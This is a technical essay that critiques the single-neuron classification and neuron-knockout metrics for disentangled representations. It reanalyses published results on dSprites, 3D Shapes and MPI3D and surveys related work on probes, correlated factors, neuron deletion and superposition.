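| PartedVAE | 0.00 | 0.00* | 18.52 | 6.61 |
| PartedVAE, some labels | 0.00 | 0.00 | 30.33* | 0.00 |
| WeakDE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.83 | 0.00 |
| MTD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

Mahon and colleagues report that the β-VAE's score on 3D Shapes falls from 99.85 on a random split to 14.75 on withheld pairs. The 99.85 seems to be the probe's average accuracy over all six factors, not its joint accuracy on size and shape. But the separate scores for size and shape on the random split imply a joint accuracy of at least 93%, so the fall is still very large. On dSprites and MPI3D, scores on withheld pairs are almost zero. Even MTD, which is trained with labels, scored between 95 and 100 on random splits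 and 0 on every set of withheld pairs.

Some entries can't be right. On MPI3D, PartedVAE scores 81.28 for shape and 91.67 for size, so it must have classified both correctly in at least 73% of the pictures, yet its joint score is 0. On 3D Shapes, PartedVAE with some labels has a joint score of 30.33 but a shape score of 0. A shape score of 0 means an accuracy of at most 25%, so the model can't have classified both size and shape correctly in more than 25% of the pictures.

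The table also seems to swap size and shape in at least one row. For all four models checked on the random split of dSprites, the printed "shape" score is within 0.01 points of the average accuracy for size minus 16.7 points, the chance level for six sizes. It is therefore unclear which of the two factors the models failed to recognise on the withheld pairs of dSprites.

### Is the probe at fault?

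Mahon and colleagues acknowledge that a low score could come from the probe instead of the code. If yellow circles are missing from training, for example, the probe may learn to rule out "circle" whenever the colour neuron indicates yellow. They think this is unlikely to matter much, because the link between a particular size and a shape would be highly nonlinear. They also ran a linear probe, which they say could not learn such a link. It did even worse, so they conclude that the probe isn't the cause.

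The linear probe's failure on new combinations gives this reply little support, because the probe often couldn't read size and shape even for familiar combinations. For the β-VAE on a random split of dSprites, it got both right in about 20% of pictures, compared with 99% for the probe with a hidden layer.

A linear probe can also learn the shortcut in some cases. Suppose the colour neuron (1 for yellow) is always right and the shape neuron (0 for square, 1 for circle) is right 90% of the time. A probe that uses only the shape neuron is 90% accurate in training. But every yellow training picture is a square, so a probe does better if it subtracts the colour neuron's value from the shape neuron's and answers "circle" only when the result exceeds 0.5. This linear rule always answers "square" for yellow pictures and is right on 93% of the training set. It gets every yellow circle wrong, although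 the shape neuron is right for 90% of them.

Mahon and colleagues are right that a linear probe can't easily single out a size in the middle of the range, but the largest and smallest sizes are at the ends, and MPI3D has only those two. A better control would be to run the single-neuron classifier on the withheld pictures. It predicts shape without access to the size neuron, so it can't learn to link shape with size.

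### The correlations

Mahon and colleagues then compared each model's joint score with SNC, NK and the older metrics. The table shows some of the correlations, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

| Metric | All image sets | 3D Shapes only |
|---|---|---|
| SNC | 0.850 | 0.849 |
| NK | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| MIG | 0.571 | 0.800 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.457 | 0.472 |
| DCI completeness | 0.414 | 0.819 |
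| SAP | 0.311 | 0.726 |

SNC ranks first in both columns, and they conclude that it is the best predictor. The journal version's abstract repeats this claim but says that most metrics correlate with the task only "to varying degrees".

These correlations rest on very few points. Each point is one model's average on one image set, so the six models (MTD was left out) give six points for 3D Shapes and 18 for all three sets. With six points, a 95% confidence interval around 0.85 runs from about 0.12 to 0.98, and the interval for MIG runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. The differences between 0.849, 0.819 and 0.800 are therefore far too small to rank the metrics. The preprint's main text gives p < 0.01 for both SNC correlations, but its appendix gives a weaker p < 0.033 for 3D Shapes.

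The correlation for SNC also depends heavily on one model, PartedVAE with some labels. It has by far the highest SNC on 3D Shapes and the highest joint score, 30.33, which conflicts with its own shape score. Recalculating from the published averages without this model lowers the correlation for SNC from 0.85 to 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.66 for MIG and 0.69 for completeness, so SNC falls behind both. The results for PartedVAE without labels are also doubtful, because two of its 3D Shapes runs appear to contain dSprites results.

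Pooling the image sets doesn't solve the problem, since it can create a correlation by itself. The averages over the six models are:

| Image set | SNC for size and shape | Joint score on withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 11.3 | 15.9 |
| dSprites | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| MPI3D | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The pooled correlation would be 0.96 even if every model scored the average for its image set, in which case SNC would be useless for choosing between models. Mahon and colleagues say that correlations within dSprites or MPI3D would be uninformative, because almost every joint score on those image sets is 0. Nearly all the evidence that SNC can distinguish better models from worse ones therefore comes from the six points for 3D Shapes.

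They also calculated SNC and NK differently from the other metrics. For this comparison, they multiplied the scores for size and shape, whereas they averaged the other metrics over all factors. For example, the β-VAE on dSprites scores about 0.28 for size and 0.25 for shape, which gives a product of 0.07. Using only size and shape makes sense because the task involves only those two factors, but it gives SNC and NK an advantage.

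An appendix applies the same restriction to several older metrics. MIG's pooled correlation hardly changes with the product (0.570) and falls to 0.514 with the mean, while SAP's doubles to 0.626 with the product. None of the older metrics has a higher correlation than SNC. But if SNC and NK are averaged over all factors, using the published averages, SNC's pooled correlation is only about 0.56, roughly the same as MIG's, and NK's is about 0.32. So SNC's lead in the pooled data depends on knowing in advance which factors the task will combine.

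### Why NK might predict less well

Mahon and colleagues expected NK to be the weaker predictor because it penalises extra copies of a factor, which don't necessarily stop a probe from recognising a new combination.

This is plausible if the encoder handles the new combination correctly. If it doesn't, a copy that mixes size with shape may be wrong for the withheld pair, and a probe that relies on this copy will fail even though the clean neuron is right. A low NK could then be a useful warning.

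Another, simpler explanation for NK's lower correlation is that removing the shape neuron barely reduces accuracy in most models, so the product of the two knockout scores is close to 0 regardless of the score for size. On 3D Shapes, the two versions of PartedVAE score 17.0 and 13.6 per cent, and the other four models all score below 0.2 per cent. NK therefore hardly distinguishes those four, although their joint scores range from 6 to 18.

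To support their explanation, Mahon and colleagues say that the disentanglement part of DCI, which they consider analogous to NK, is also a poor predictor. Its published correlation on 3D Shapes is 0.472, but the correlation calculated from the averages in their appendix is about 0.70.

### Is a disentangled code enough?

Earlier experiments had found little connection between disentanglement and compositional generalisation. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and 3D Shapes with some combinations missing. The models succeeded when the missing pictures were a small group defined by all the factors, such as ellipses in one size range, in one corner and at certain angles. They failed when a whole range was missing, such as all squares in the right half of the picture. More disentangled models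 did no better. They tended to draw another shape in the right place, while entangled models tended to draw a blob there. Even a decoder given the true factor values could not draw the missing squares.

Mahon and colleagues object that this experiment measured the models' success by the pixels of the reconstructed pictures, so the decoder could have caused the errors. They therefore tested the encoder's code. But Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) had already done so in *Lost in Latent Space*, which the preprint doesn't discuss. They used a task that produces highly disentangled codes, with alignment scores typically above 0.95 on the training pictures. The encoders still misplaced the combinations missing from training, often giving them codes that belonged to familiar combinations. Encoders trained with labels to output the factor values directly made the same kind of error.

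The models succeeded when the two factors affected different parts of the picture. An encoder that had never seen certain floor colours with certain wall colours could handle the new pairs, because it could infer the floor colour from one set of pixels and the wall colour from another. Shape and position together determine the same pixels, as do shape and size. By this standard, Mahon and colleagues tested one of the hard cases, and their near-zero scores agree with the earlier failures.

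*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested SlotAttention, an architecture that divides a picture into objects. SlotAttention solved some of the missing-range conditions that earlier models had failed, but it still had difficulty with shape.

A model with a perfect code can still fail on new combinations if the layers that use the code mix the factors. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained a decoder to draw a bright spot from its exact horizontal and vertical coordinates. The training positions formed a square ring, so they covered every horizontal and every vertical coordinate but included no spots in the middle. Given coordinates in the middle, the decoder drew several spots, apparently by overlaying training pictures that shared one of the coordinates.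 Measurements showed that later layers increasingly mixed the two coordinates. The decoder generalised well only when changes to the architecture or the training pictures forced it to represent each coordinate separately in the picture itself.

This undermines the assumption that new combinations "should not present any difficulty" for a truly disentangled code. It also strengthens the objection about the probe, because the probe is another network trained on a code with some combinations missing. It doesn't contradict the correlations that Mahon and colleagues found, since Liang and colleagues studied decoders, not encoders.

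Lippl and Stachenfeld used theory to study codes in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, and asked when such codes allow a model to generalise to new combinations. According to Liang and colleagues, Lippl and Stachenfeld found many ways a model with a disentangled code can still fail.

Some recent work also suggests that the axes matter less than SNC assumes. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) concludes that factors need to vary along straight, perpendicular directions. The diagonal code meets this condition. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (Geyer, 2024) reports that scores based on perpendicular directions correlate more strongly with performance on later tasks than the usual disentanglement metrics do.

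How much disentanglement a test requires depends on which combinations are missing from training. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 supervised vision models and varied c, the minimum number of factor values that each test picture shares with its closest training picture. A model that blends two factors can still pass if c is at least 2, because the blended pair may have appeared in training, but it can't rely on this when c = 1. Accuracy mostly fell as c decreased, and no model could handle values that were absent from training (c = 0).

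The same reasoning shows why SNC can't predict the size–shape task perfectly. SNC for shape falls whether a code blends shape with size or with horizontal position. A code that blends shape with size should fail on a withheld size–shape pair, but one that blends shape with horizontal position needn't, because the training set still contains every combination of those two factors.

Camposampiero and colleagues also changed the architecture to keep factors separate, which tests causation more directly than a correlation does. Their Attribute Invariant Networks improved accuracy on new combinations by 23.43% over the baselines with 16% more parameters, whereas a separate network for each factor needed 600% more.

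Studies disagree about whether a more disentangled code generalises better. Xu and colleagues tested this with random splits of the combinations. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) sums up their results and those of Montero and colleagues as showing no correlation for VAE-based models, or even an inverse one. Mahon and colleagues found a positive correlation, but almost entirely on one image set. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* reports that Abbasi and colleagues also found a positive correlation in CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with text. Those with more disentangled representations were more accurate on unfamiliar pairs of objects and attributes.

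*When Does Disentanglement Enable Compositional Generalization* (2026) supports a positive link in models of language. It derives an upper limit on the error for new combinations. This limit grows with the mutual information between the part of the code that holds basic elements, such as "jump", and the part that holds the relations between them. A network designed to separate the two parts scored 99.2% on one test of new commands after four examples, while a similar network without the separation scored 38.3%. But the first network also had extra supervision and a grammar-based procedure at test time, so separation alone may not explain the gain. The paper also reports a correlation of about 0.9 between MIG and accuracy, but this is based on only four points and has a 95% interval from about −0.45 to almost 1, so it can't settle the disagreement either.

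## What else can make the scores wrong?

The calculations so far assumed that the factors vary independently, as they do in dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D. In most other data the factors are correlated, which can give a perfectly aligned code a low NK. Both scores also depend on the tester's choices, such as how to train the probe and which properties to count as factors.

### Correlated factors

Suppose 45% of the pictures show blue squares, 45% yellow circles, 5% blue circles and 5% yellow squares. Each colour and each shape still appears in half of the pictures, but the colour can be guessed from the shape with 90% accuracy. If one neuron holds the colour and another holds the shape, a probe without the colour neuron can use the shape neuron to guess the colour. NK for colour is therefore 10 points instead of 50, even though each factor has its own neuron and the score should be high.

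The table gives the averages over colour and shape for three codes, assuming ideal probes. NK is in raw percentage points.

| Code | SNC, unrelated factors | SNC, 90% agreement | NK, unrelated factors | NK, 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Rotated (colour plus shape, colour minus shape) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Two copies of colour, nothing about shape | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

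If the factors are correlated enough to agree in more than 75% of pictures, NK ranks the rotated code above the aligned one. The rotated code's averages also don't show how unequal its neurons are. The sum now predicts either factor with 95% accuracy and the difference with only 55%, so the factor assigned to the sum has an SNC of 0.9 and the other has 0.1.

SNC has the opposite problem with the last code. None of the network's neurons respond to shape, but a copy of the colour neuron predicts shape with 90% accuracy, which gives shape an SNC of 0.8. The full probe also reaches 90%, so it doesn't reveal the mistake.

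The simplest remedy is to run both tests on a balanced sample, with equal numbers of all four kinds of picture. NK for the aligned code then returns to 50, and SNC for shape in the last code falls to 0. But this leaves less data. Out of 10,000 pictures, only 500 show blue circles and 500 show yellow squares, so a balanced sample can contain at most 2,000, and balancing is impossible if a combination never occurs.

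Another remedy is to hold shape constant by testing colour separately among squares and among circles. Among squares, 90% of pictures are blue, so removing the colour neuron still lowers the aligned code's accuracy only from 100% to 90%. But knowing the shape alone gives 90% accuracy, so the largest possible drop is 10 points, and dividing the drop by this maximum gives the aligned code a perfect score of 1. The rotated code scores 0, because among squares either of its neurons alone identifies the colour.

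This method doesn't work for SNC. If the tester fits new bins within each group, the rotated code gets a perfect SNC score, because the sum of colour and shape varies only with colour when shape is fixed. Balanced sampling is the better remedy.

### Definitions that allow dependence

One can also change the definition of disentanglement, as Almudévar, Ortega and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Measuring Disentanglement for non-Independent Factors of Variation*, did. They point out that if two factors are dependent, a neuron that holds one of them must also carry information about the other. So they ask what information remains once one factor or neuron is known:

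- A neuron is **modular** if, once we know its factor, the other factors tell us nothing more about the neuron's value.
- A factor is **compact** if, once we know its neuron, the other neurons tell us nothing more about the factor.
- A code is **explicit** if, once we know the code, the input tells us nothing more about the factor.

The aligned code above meets all three conditions no matter how strongly colour and shape are correlated. To measure modularity, the method compares how well a neuron can be predicted from one factor and from all the factors. It measures compactness the same way, with the roles of factors and neurons reversed.

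Almudévar and colleagues tested their scores on a constructed code in which three neurons each hold the cosine of a different factor and a fourth is noise. They changed only the third factor, making it either independent of the other two or their average.

| Score | Third factor independent | Third factor is the average |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.827 | 0.638 |
| SAP | 0.984 | 0.515 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.988 | 0.099 |
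| DCI completeness | 0.992 | 0.282 |
| New modularity score | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| New compactness score | 0.999 | 0.999 |

They didn't test SNC or NK, but the results follow from the definitions. SNC would stay high, because each neuron still determines its factor. NK would fall to about 0 for all three factors, since any two of them determine the third.

They also trained a labelled variational autoencoder on handwritten digits from 0 to 3. Each digit was red or green on a black or white background, with probabilities that depended on the digit. A linear classifier given one neuron identified the digit in 99.25% of pictures and each colour in 100%, so SNC would be almost perfect. But the digit alone predicts the background with 80% accuracy, so NK for the background could be at most about 20 points instead of 50. If the two colours were independent for any given digit, they would together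 identify the digit 64% of the time, which would limit its NK to about 36 points instead of 75.

The new definitions don't replace NK, however. A code with two exact copies of the colour neuron meets all three conditions, because a second copy adds nothing once we know the first. The formal version of compactness therefore checks whether a neuron is sufficient, as SNC does, but not whether it is necessary. (Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, published the final version of this work.)

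### Testing the metrics on constructed codes

Joshi and colleagues studied such failures more systematically in February 2026. They focused on *identifiability*, meaning that a code recovers the true factors apart from permitted changes, such as reordering or rescaling. They generated factor values and turned them into codes with fixed formulas rather than trained networks, usually with five factors and 1,000 samples. Any wrong score therefore had to come from the metric, the number of samples or the metric's own probe.

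They varied the assumptions about how the factors relate to each other and about the form of the code. The factors could be independent, correlated, or determined by one or several of the others. In an electrical circuit, for example, temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so only two of these four factors can vary freely. The code could hold each factor in its own neuron, mix the factors, omit some of them, spread them over extra neurons, or contain only noise.

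The study concentrated on the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), R² and DCI disentanglement. MCC matches each factor to its own neuron, as SNC does, but averages the correlations instead of the accuracies. It was the most common metric in a review of 62 papers, 25 of which relied on it. R² here measures how well a regression on the whole code predicts the factors. Joshi and colleagues proposed four properties a good metric should have, and none of the three metrics had all four.

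| Desired property | MCC | DCI disentanglement | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between factors doesn't affect the score | No: up to 0.97 for a mixed code | Partly: near 0 even for moderate mixing | Yes |
| The score is 1 only if the code recovers every freely varying factor | No: 1 even with one factor left | Partly: results conflict | Partly: can miss that several factors determine another |
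| Extra neurons don't affect the score | No: falls for distributed codes | No: rises for linear mixtures | No: falls for some nonlinear codes |
| Noise scores about 0 | No: 0.83 with one neuron per two samples | Partly: rises when samples are few | Yes |

(An introductory figure in the paper describes R² as robust to extra neurons, but the later results contradict this.)

A small example shows how correlation raises MCC. Let one neuron be the first factor plus half the second, and the other be the second factor plus half the first. If the factors have equal variance and correlation ρ, each neuron's correlation with its matched factor is

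(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ).

This is 0.89 for unrelated factors and 0.99 for factors with ρ = 0.9, although the neurons mix the factors in the same proportions in both cases.

The result for missing factors is less clear. Joshi and colleagues state that DCI disentanglement stays perfect when a code loses nine of ten factors, and they offer a proof. A factor that no neuron helps to predict has an importance of 0 for every neuron, so it has no weight in the average. But according to the caption to the experiment, DCI declined steadily as factors were removed, and MCC was the metric that stayed at 1. The software may explain the difference, because many decision-tree programs rescale each factor's importances to add up to 1, so a factor that no neuron predicts would still count.

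When the codes were pure noise, MCC was about 0.3 with one neuron for every ten samples and about 0.95 with as many neurons as samples. Some of the many random correlations are large by chance, and the matching step picks those. The paper gives √(2 ln m / n) as an approximate lower limit for the MCC of such codes, with m neurons and n samples. It recommends caution whenever m/n is above 0.1, but the limit depends much more on the number of samples than on the number of neurons. At that ratio, it is 0.21 with 10 neurons and 100 samples but only 0.02 with 4,096 neurons and 40,960 samples.

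### Which of these failures affect SNC and NK?

Joshi and colleagues didn't test SNC or NK, and they excluded factors with discrete values, the kind SNC uses. The following conclusions are therefore inferences from the definitions.

Correlated factors should affect both scores, as the codes above show. SNC can be too high for the same reason as MCC, while NK can be too low.

Missing factors should be less of a problem. If a code has ten neurons but holds only one of ten factors, the other nine factors must be matched to noise neurons and score 0. The average SNC is then 0.1, and nine of the ten NK scores are also 0. But a code would also score lower for leaving out a redundant factor. If current and resistance have their own neurons and voltage doesn't, voltage gets an SNC and an NK of 0, even though the code determines it completely. A full probe would show this by predicting voltage accurately.

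Extra neurons can lower both scores when they share a factor or repeat it, as the earlier examples of joint and redundant coding showed. Extra noise neurons give SNC's matching step more chances to find an accidental match. This affects NK less because it compares two probes that should both perform at chance on new pictures.

We can estimate the size of the effect on SNC for a balanced two-valued factor. If the neuron's values are split into two equal halves, the chance-adjusted accuracy equals the correlation between the halves and the factor, so the formula for MCC also applies to SNC. With 1,000 noise neurons and 200 pictures, SNC would be about 0.26 if the tester used the same pictures to choose the neuron and to score it. With ten neurons and all 737,280 pictures in dSprites, it would be below 0.003, so this effect can't explain the published results on that dataset.

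### Choices made by the tester

The next table lists the usual direction of each error and a control that can expose it.

| Choice | Effect on SNC | Effect on NK | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe too simple to read the other neurons | None | Too high | Larger probes |
| Probe poorly trained | None | Erratic, often too low | Longer training, several seeds |
| Too many bins | Too high on the pictures used to label them | Only through the choice of neuron | Held-out pictures, different numbers of bins |
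| Choosing and scoring a neuron on the same pictures | Too high | Too low if the wrong neuron is chosen | Separate pictures, shuffled labels |
| Averaging over factors and runs | Hides differences | Hides differences | Separate results |
| Leaving out a factor that shares a neuron | Too high | Too high | Predicting the neuron from its factor |
| Listing a factor that others determine | Often too low | Too low | Checking how well the factors predict each other |
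| Merging a factor's values into fewer groups | Often higher | Often lower | Finer and coarser groups |

An extra neuron can't make an ideal probe less accurate, because the probe can ignore it. A clearly negative NK score is therefore a sign that something went wrong in training. In the second run of PartedVAE on dSprites, Mahon and colleagues list an accuracy for size of 57.3% with all the neurons and 67.2% without the matched one. If these figures are correct, the probe with all the neurons was at least 9.9 points less accurate than it could have been, a gap larger than many of the NK scores in the same study.

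Poor training can also lower NK without making it negative. In the fifth β-TCVAE run on MPI3D, the full probe identified shape in 68% of pictures, compared with 82% to 87% in the other runs. The probe without the matched neuron was also less accurate than usual, and NK was 12 points instead of 16 to 20. The linear probe's accuracy was normal, which suggests that the probes with a hidden layer had trained poorly, although the code could also have been harder to read.

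Training each probe several times on the same code would separate these explanations, since training a new autoencoder for each run also changes the code. Researchers should also try several probe sizes and increase the amount of training until the accuracies stop changing. They should score large probes on pictures not used in training, because if a probe can memorise its training pictures both with and without the matched neuron, NK on those pictures will be close to 0 whatever the code contains.

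The type of probe also affects the scores. Almudévar and colleagues found that their explicitness score fell from 0.994 to 0.910 when they replaced a clean code with one whose neurons mixed the factors. DCI's informativeness score stayed near 0.985, so most of the information remained. They attribute the drop to regressors with too little capacity to decode the mixture.

**Bins.** Suppose a tester has 100 pictures, half blue and half yellow, and divides the values of a noise neuron into 50 bins with two pictures each. In about half the bins, both pictures have the same colour, so labelling the bin with that colour gives two correct answers. In the rest, either label is correct for one picture. Accuracy is therefore about 75% and SNC is 0.5, even though the neuron contains no information about colour. On new pictures, accuracy would average 50%.

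The standard version of SNC uses only one bin per factor value, which limits this effect. But the mutual information used to match factors to neurons also depends on binning. In the example with 50 bins, the estimated mutual information would be about half a bit, although the true value is 0. The tester could then match a factor to the wrong neuron and remove that neuron in the knockout test. Repeating the matching with half as many bins and with twice as many would show whether the matches are stable.

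**Selection.** A safer procedure is to divide the pictures into three sets. The tester uses the first to match neurons to factors, the second to set the bins and train the probes, and the third to compute the scores. The tester can then repeat the whole procedure, including the matching, with the factor's labels randomly shuffled among the pictures. Any SNC that remains is a product of the method. Joshi and colleagues similarly recommend replacing the code with random numbers and reporting the resulting score alongside the real one.

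When factors are correlated, the shuffle needs to preserve the correlation. In the earlier example, the tester could shuffle the colours separately among squares and among circles, which keeps the 90% agreement between colour and shape. A full probe trained on the shuffled colours could still reach 90% accuracy by using the shape. Correlation alone makes that accuracy possible, so the tester would see that the aligned code's NK of 10 points is as high as it can be.

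**Averaging.** A single failed run can change an average considerably. For PartedVAE with some labels on dSprites, Mahon and colleagues report an average NK of 14.5, which includes the failed run mentioned earlier. That run's knockout accuracies seem to come from another run, which gives it an impossible NK of about −19. Without it, the average is 22.9. Averages over factors can also mislead. The β-VAE's NK of 39.9 on dSprites combines a drop of about 72 points for horizontal position with one of about 0.3 points for shape. Researchers should therefore publish the results for each factor and run, and check that the full probe works before calculating NK.

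The scores can mislead if the tester leaves out a factor. When the earlier neuron with values 0 to 3 is paired with a noise neuron, it gets perfect scores for colour although it also carries shape. The tester can see this only from the low scores for shape, so a tester who listed only colour would conclude that the code was perfectly aligned.

Predicting the neuron from its listed factor can reveal such a hidden factor. Colour can't predict whether the neuron is 0 or 1 for blue pictures, so something else must affect it. In the experiment with coloured digits, Almudévar and colleagues predicted each of the three neurons from its factor with a mean squared error of about 0.001, so other influences had little effect. They call a neuron *minimal* if its factor determines it completely, and prefer this to modularity because it also rules out unlisted influences.

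The number of values each factor is divided into also affects the scores. As calculated earlier, the rotated code has an SNC of 0.10 when both factors have ten values. If the tester only asks whether a factor's value is in the lower or upper half of its range, the accuracy is 75%, SNC rises to 0.5, and chance-adjusted NK falls from 0.90 to 0.5. The network is the same in both cases, so scores are comparable only between tests that use the same factors divided into the same values.

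## Can the tests be used on large networks?

In principle, SNC and NK work on a network of any size. For a language model, a researcher can label texts as positive or negative, find the neuron that best predicts the label, and train a probe on the remaining neurons. But the scores are harder to interpret than on dSprites, because the model wasn't trained to give sentiment its own neuron and there is no complete list of the factors in ordinary text. An average over factors therefore depends on which ones the researcher included, and one-to-one matching can't reveal that a neuron also carries a property the researcher left out.

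The number of neurons also affects both scores. A language model can have hundreds of thousands, so some will fit the labels by chance. By the earlier estimate, the best of 524,000 noise neurons would have an SNC of about 0.16 on 1,000 examples if the researcher chose and scored it on the same examples. In a larger network, other neurons are also more likely to carry the same information as the matched neuron, which lowers NK.

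### The sentiment neuron

The best-known candidate for an aligned neuron in a language model comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network reads text one character at a time and updates an internal state of 4,096 neurons. They then trained a logistic regression to tell positive from negative reviews from the network's final state, and noticed that one neuron corresponded directly to sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this neuron gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 neurons. They took this to suggest that this neuron held almost all the sentiment information the model retained.

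Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, added the missing knockout test. They used the published network and trained the classifier on all the neurons, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on all the neurons except that one. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column is NK with a linear probe, calculated as the difference between the two columns before it.

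| Reviews | Sentiment neuron alone | All neurons | All but the sentiment neuron | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 88.52 | 91.76 | 91.87 | −0.11 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 84.52 | 87.52 | 86.96 | 0.56 |
| Customer reviews | 88.33 | 91.38 | 90.72 | 0.66 |
| IMDB | 91.46 | 92.28 | 91.77 | 0.51 |

About half of the IMDB reviews are positive, so the neuron's SNC there is about 0.83, while its chance-adjusted NK is only 0.01. These scores are close to those for the duplicated code earlier. Radford and colleagues' comparison showed that the other neurons add little to the sentiment neuron, but not that they contain little information about sentiment. A linear probe can miss information in the remaining neurons, which would make NK too high, but here it missed very little.

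Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random groups of 100 neurons, and most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. A random group of 100 from 4,096 neurons has only about a 2% chance of including the sentiment neuron, so nearly all of these classifiers did not use it. They also suggest that the neuron can hinder classification, but the evidence for this is weaker. If they used the standard Stanford test set of 1,821 sentences, the classifier got only two more sentences right with the neuron removed.

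It's also unclear which factor the network's final state represents. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used the average state over the whole text was hardly affected. The final state seems to depend heavily on the sentiment of the most recent words, which usually agrees with the sentiment of the whole review, so a test that lists only one factor can't distinguish between the two.

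### Available information and used information

Radford and colleagues also fixed the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews, and the reviews came out mostly positive or mostly negative, respectively. So the network uses this neuron to generate text, even though a probe can predict sentiment without it.

NK measures what information is still available without a neuron. Deleting the neuron inside the running network, by fixing its value so that it no longer depends on the input, shows how much the later layers rely on it. Either test can give a larger drop than the other. Suppose blue and yellow pictures are equally common, and a network has to name a picture's colour or do some other task. The figures are drops in percentage points, calculated for ideal cases.

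| Neuron removed | NK for colour | Drop in the network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only colour neuron, and the task is to name the colour | 50 | 50 |
| Only colour neuron, but the task is to name the shape | 50 | 0 |
| One of two copies, and later layers read only this one | 0 | 50 |
| One of two copies, and later layers read only the other | 0 | 0 |

To delete a neuron, researchers must choose a value to put in its place, and an unusual value can disrupt the later layers for reasons unrelated to the lost information. They commonly use zero. In convolutional networks (image networks that apply the same small filters across the whole picture), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing units at their average value did more damage than setting them to zero.

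### Deleting selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues used deletion to ask whether neurons with a clear meaning matter more than the rest. They studied networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet). For each unit, they calculated

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

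Selectivity hardly predicted the damage from deleting a unit. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where the negative relationship came mostly from early layers. Replacing selectivity with mutual information gave similar results. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in their plain-language account, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

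Part of the explanation may be that they measured damage over all classes together. If deleting a cat neuron made a network fail on every cat but on nothing else, its accuracy over 1,000 equally common classes would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy for each class separately and found that some units matter a great deal for particular classes. The study also applied a random rotation to the units and deleted the resulting directions instead. The original units were more specialised than these directions, which is direct evidence that specialisation is aligned with individual units in these networks. Deleting units and deleting random directions differed little in their effect on overall accuracy. The same baseline would be useful for SNC, since a score that is just as high after a random rotation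 isn't evidence of alignment.

Redundancy may be another part of the explanation. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that later researchers got the same result when they deleted single units, but that cumulative deletions suggested selectivity is beneficial. Copies in other units may have hidden its value in the single-unit tests. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that all such experiments delete units from a network that was trained with those units present, so they can't show whether a network needs to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised selectivity during training.

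Morcos and colleagues also deleted groups of units, and found that networks that classified new pictures more accurately depended less on any few units. Across 192 CIFAR-10 models, robustness to deletion had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. They also explain how *dropout*, a common training method that switches off a random fraction of the units at each step, can produce redundancy. A network with enough capacity can compensate for the missing units by copying the information in one unit to several others. A network trained this way could have a low NK for every factor without mixing any of them.

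### More features than neurons

Large networks may also represent more features than they have neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Superposition works best for features that are rarely present together.

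Suppose a layer has ten neurons, and each feature switches on its own set of three. There are 120 such sets, so the layer can represent 120 features, and each neuron responds to 36 of them. If exactly one feature is present at a time, a linear probe can detect feature A, which uses neurons 1, 2 and 3, by checking whether all three are on. But if two other features are present together, one using neurons 1, 2 and 4 and the other using 3, 5 and 6, the probe detects A by mistake, which researchers call *interference*.

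A single neuron is almost useless for detecting A. If all the features are equally common, neuron 1 is on for every case of A, but only one in 36 of the cases where it is on is a case of A. A common score for rare features is F1, which combines *precision* (the share of detections that are correct) and *recall* (the share of true cases detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

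For neuron 1, this is only 0.05, although the probe on all ten neurons scores 1. NK is 0 because each input turns on exactly three neurons, so whether neuron 1 was on can be worked out from the other nine. Superposition can therefore produce low scores on both tests even when a linear probe on the whole layer is perfect.

The result depends heavily on the test set. If half of the examples contain A and the rest contain the other features in equal shares, neuron 1 classifies 85% of them correctly and has an SNC of 0.71. Balanced samples solve the problems that unequal frequencies cause for SNC, but they hide most of the other features that activate the neuron.

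Low scores don't prove superposition either. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is *polysemantic*, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists causes of this other than superposition. One is that features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. The rotated code from earlier is an example, since it has two neurons for two factors and no superposition.

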